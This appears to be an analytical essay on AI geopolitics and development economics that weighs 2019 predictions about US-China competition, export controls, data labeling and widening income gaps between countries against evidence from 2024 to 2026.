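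In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not say that they had paused. They justified the testing as a way to give defenders more time, and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". They saw no immediate threat to the public, but said everyone should move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

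The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who a day earlier had published an argument against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agreed that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and work closely with security agencies. But she thought holding back publication was different from holding back discovery. She argued that mathematical results would not stay within one country or a few companies, and that a pause would not prevent an adversary from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. Her reasoning is close to what Weber and Stanton had said about basic science.

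Her argument still allows that secrecy about methods could delay a rival. If the rival needs another year to find the same weakness, banks and governments have a year to replace the old encryption. Secrecy can therefore be useful even if it eventually fails, provided they use that time.

### The case for and against controls

The same reasoning applies to chips. People can support controls even if they expect China to catch up eventually, as long as they think a shortage of computing power slows Chinese research. Weber and Stanton expected early advantages to build on one another, so that market leaders would pull away for a time. If so, the effects of a delay might outlast the delay itself. This compounding could be stronger than they expected in 2019 if AI increasingly speeds up AI research.

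One objection is that better algorithms weaken the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a sixth each year. If the controls left a Chinese company with a sixth of an American rival's computing power, the Chinese company could match the rival's current model in about a year. The rival would have improved its model by then, so China might stay behind, but it would still have the abilities the controls were meant to deny it.

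Controls also encourage China to build its own chips. Huang argues that the United States does best when the world's AI runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers. Selling older chips to China would fit both principles and earn Nvidia money. But Beijing was already trying to replace foreign technology before 2022. Harrell traces the effort to Edward Snowden's revelations about American spying in 2013. Easing the controls might slow that effort but would probably not end it.

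Pascal and Hwang objected to the idea of an AI arms race. They asked what the two countries were racing toward, since machine learning is a collection of methods with many uses and it is unclear what winning would mean. Weber and Stanton, who wrote of countries "winning the race", had not addressed that question. Pascal and Hwang did want the United States to lead, including in military AI, but they thought leadership also meant setting rules, spreading the benefits and preventing a catastrophic conflict. They also thought that treating AI as an arms race would make it harder to share data and software. They proposed official talks with China and Russia on AI in nuclear command, as well as joint work by American and Chinese researchers.

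Some of their argument has held up well. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chinese companies have kept publishing their models despite the rivalry. But Pascal and Hwang also wrote that AI was "not a strategic weapon" and would bring only gradual military improvements for the foreseeable future. That claim is harder to defend now that AI has found weaknesses in encryption that governments and armies may rely on. Even on encryption, the two countries have a common interest. The United States can keep the methods of attack secret while China adopts the same public post-quantum standards.

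## What did she expect competition in AI to do to other countries?

Stanton and her co-authors expected AI to widen income gaps both between countries and within them. In both 2019 pieces on competition, they contrasted this with globalized manufacturing, which had increased inequality within many countries but reduced it between them. They also thought the countries left behind could become a danger to those in the lead.

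### From the Great Convergence to "superstar economies"

The economist Richard Baldwin calls the narrowing of income gaps between countries during recent globalization the Great Convergence. Weber and Stanton attributed it partly to China's growth, which also helped other developing countries. Freer trade in manufactured goods let poorer countries sell to richer ones, and low-cost factory work gave poor countries a first step toward faster growth.

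Many countries never got far up that ladder. In *The Next Great Divergence*, a set of slides on a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report, Schellekens (2025) describes the convergence as "only great for some". Weber and Stanton's emphasis on China fits this description, but they did not discuss the countries that had gained little from globalization.

They expected AI to concentrate wealth in a few "superstar economies". Countries that started early would have an advantage, and their early success would lead to more success. Stanton and colleagues had described one such loop in August. Apps generate data about their users, and companies use the data to train more accurate algorithms and make more valuable products. Better products presumably attract more users, who generate more data. The most advanced work also depends on small groups of highly talented people, so a latecomer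 cannot catch up simply by hiring a large workforce, as it could in textiles or electronics assembly.

Weber and Stanton compared the result to California, where San Francisco and the Bay Area have pulled far ahead of the rural parts of the state. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because rural Californians can move to San Francisco and share a state government that taxes its companies, while most people in poor countries have neither advantage. The August study added that talent and wealth would gather in certain cities, which could raise land and housing prices and change who lives there.

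Poor countries could no longer count on low-cost manufacturing, and Weber and Stanton saw no obvious replacement. Middle-income countries had more capital, but it was unclear how they should use it. They wrote that machine learning did not yet offer a formula for development, as industrial globalization had.

### The danger to the leaders

In August, Stanton and colleagues wrote that "extreme divergence in national outcomes could drive widespread instability", but did not explain how. In October, Weber and Stanton argued that rising wealth in poorer countries had made international relations more stable, even while inequality at home divided many societies. A country that expects to get richer under the existing order has something to lose by upsetting it. If AI removed that prospect, the losers might "disrupt or attack the leaders rather than try to compete". Weber and Stanton mentioned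 digital insecurity in the same passage, so they probably had cyberattacks in mind.

They offered no example of a country that turned hostile because it had fallen behind economically, and poor countries often have strong reasons not to provoke rich ones. Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, has since made a more modest version of the argument. He told a briefing in Geneva that rising inequality between countries would affect rich ones through security problems and undocumented migration (Khaleej Times, 2025). Migration is easier to foresee because it does not require a government to decide to attack.

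### Could data labeling or cheap electricity help?

The August study was more hopeful about its slow starters, a group that included most developing countries. It described data collection and data labeling as their most immediate opportunities. Labeling, it argued, had an especially low barrier to entry because sorting pictures requires some computer skills but no English.

They named two developing countries that already had a place in the chain. Kenya could collect a lot of data because, by their figures, 83 percent of its people used the internet. Brazil had used cheap energy to enter the market for hyperscale data centers. Its electricity cost $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than $0.20 in Western Europe. South Africa ($0.09), Indonesia ($0.10) and Argentina ($0.01) might have a similar advantage.

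The study's own figures make cheap electricity look less important. Germany and Brazil each had between 3 and 5 percent of hyperscale data centers, and the United Kingdom had a larger share. Argentina had by far the cheapest power on the list but does not appear in the data center chart. Companies evidently also care about things such as reliable connections, nearby customers and political stability. Stanton and her co-authors also called data storage capital-intensive, which is a serious obstacle for a country with little capital.

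Two months later, Weber and Stanton, who had both signed the August study, called labeling "extremely low-value-add work" that people could do anywhere over the internet. They thought workers would learn little from it that could lead to designing algorithms or developing products. Both views can hold if labeling provides income now without leading to better work. However, the August study does not include that warning, and a development agency that read only that study might have funded labeling.

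The evidence since then favors the October view. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, cite early studies that found sweatshop conditions, exploitation and an unequal international division of digital work. They also describe how AI vendors obscure how much human labor goes into their products. This secrecy probably makes it harder for a labeling company to build a reputation and move to better-paid work. China's practice of hiring labelers at home also leaves less work for people in other poor countries.

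Schellekens takes a more favorable view, listing data labeling among the "new high-value roles" that AI could create. He gives no figures on pay or promotion, and elsewhere in his slides he expects AI to both help and compete with millions of online gig workers. Muldoon and colleagues document bad conditions, but that doesn't show that nobody advances. The best test would be to follow labelers and their employers for several years and see how many move into more skilled work.

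### The advice to slow starters

Stanton and colleagues advised governments to study where in the chain they might have a comparative advantage, meaning the work they could do at the lowest cost relative to their other options. They said development agencies could build tools for this analysis and fund strategies to help slow starters find a place in the chain. They also said researchers should work out which step creates the most value.

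The authors admitted that this last question was still open, which limits the rest of their advice. They had shown where each step takes place but not how much money it earns, so they could not tell Kenya whether to invest in data collection or something else. They expected the answer to vary by country and over time. A data center's profits, for instance, depend on local energy prices and data localization laws. Hardware may be obsolete after three years, while a well-trained data scientist can be productive for decades. That is a good argument for spending on education, though a poor country may lose the benefit if the scientist emigrates.

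Stock prices since then offer a partial answer. Muldoon and colleagues put Nvidia's value at over $3 trillion and its share of the most advanced AI chips at 80 to 95 percent. TSMC, which manufactures most of these chips, depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for essential equipment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. Share prices are an imperfect measure of value, but these companies operate in some of the parts of the chain that are hardest for a newcomer to enter.

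The October interview also brings out a drawback of looking for a comparative advantage. A country with low wages and few engineers may well find that its advantage lies in labeling. If Weber and Stanton were right that people learn little from labeling, following the advice could keep the country in that work, whereas South Korea and Taiwan became rich by moving beyond what they did most cheaply in 1960.

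Schellekens recommends that countries with the least capacity start with electricity, internet connections, affordable devices and AI tools that work offline, and invest in computing and local data centers later. He is mainly concerned with helping people use AI, whereas Stanton and her co-authors wanted countries to find a role in producing it.

### Has the gap widened?

Figures on AI use give some support to the 2019 forecast. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives second-quarter shares of 28.8 and 16.2 percent, which widened the gap from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. However, use grew by about 5 percent in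 both groups, so the South was not falling further behind in proportional terms.

Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own platforms and adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access. Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

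The ranking of countries by AI use fits the superstar theory less well. The United Arab Emirates (70.1 percent) and Singapore (64.3 percent) lead, while the United States, which builds the best models, is 21st with 33 percent. Evidently a country can use AI widely without leading in making it, and money and infrastructure matter more. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that the gap widens sharply in countries where income per head is below $20,000, and that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. Language is another barrier. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, use is lower in countries whose main languages have little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos.

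UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that nearly 70 percent of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries. Most of the world's people also live in those countries, so the figure alone doesn't show that they are catching up with rich ones. In many low-income countries, only about 5 percent of people use AI.

The economic benefits of AI appear to be more concentrated than its use. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), values the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year. It finds that almost all of this value in developing economies goes to a small group of professionals. The value is more widely spread in high-income countries, and is becoming less concentrated in many of them. At least by this measure, which does not cover profits or lost jobs, the 2019 prediction of greater inequality within countries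 therefore looks better supported for poor countries than for rich ones.

Economists at the IMF have also modeled the effect on national incomes. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would help poorer countries but probably not close the gap. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, expect incomes to diverge because advanced economies are ready to adopt AI earlier. They expect the divergence to be temporary but possibly long-lasting, which is close to Weber and Stanton's view that leaders would pull away "at least for a time". Within countries, Che and colleagues expect the highly skilled to gain most, along with older households that own assets, since more of national income would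 go to capital and less to wages.

AI may also harm poor countries before it benefits them. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* describes a paper by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that covers 135 countries. The paper finds that generative AI affects more jobs in advanced economies, but that weak digital infrastructure in developing ones may delay the productivity gains until after the disruption has begun. Schellekens adds that call centers are highly exposed and that countries such as Vietnam and the Philippines have less money than rich ones to retrain workers. Weber and Stanton had worried about the loss of factory work as a route out of poverty, and AI now threatens some of the office work that might have replaced it.

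These are forecasts, and it is too early to tell whether AI has widened income gaps between countries. They do not imply that poor countries will get poorer, since a country can grow faster because of AI and still fall further behind one that gains more. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) suggests that AI could raise annual growth in Asia and the Pacific by about two percentage points.

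### Cheap and open models

The main reason for optimism is that AI is getting cheaper quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

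The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, also has to pay for equipment and staff to check the results, and those costs fall much more slowly.

Open models add to the effect. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading models. In *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis written in cooperation with Austria's defense ministry, Späth (2026) argues that other countries therefore don't need to build leading models of their own. He separates the contest between the United States and China for first place from the contest among other countries,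 which can get sufficient capabilities from existing models. Ukraine, which is not a leading developer of models, has more than 200 companies involved in making AI-powered drones.

Späth thinks almost no country can control every part of the technology, so governments should choose whom to depend on and negotiate the terms. He says open models are an equalizer only "for now". Leading companies are trying to stop others from copying their models, and if the companies succeeded, poorer countries would lose much of this benefit.

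His argument is convincing for a country like Austria, which has reliable electricity, good universities and money to spend. It is less convincing as an answer to Weber and Stanton's concern about poor countries. Cheaper models do little for people without electricity or internet access. A year-old model may be good enough for a school or a clinic, but a company that exports software could still lose customers to rivals with the newest one. A poor country gains from using cheap AI, but most of the profits from making it still go elsewhere.

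The attacks that Weber and Stanton feared could even become more likely as AI costs fall. In 2019, a country that had fallen far behind would have struggled to build AI tools for hacking. Now it can download a capable model, and the price of running it keeps dropping, even if the country's economy isn't catching up.
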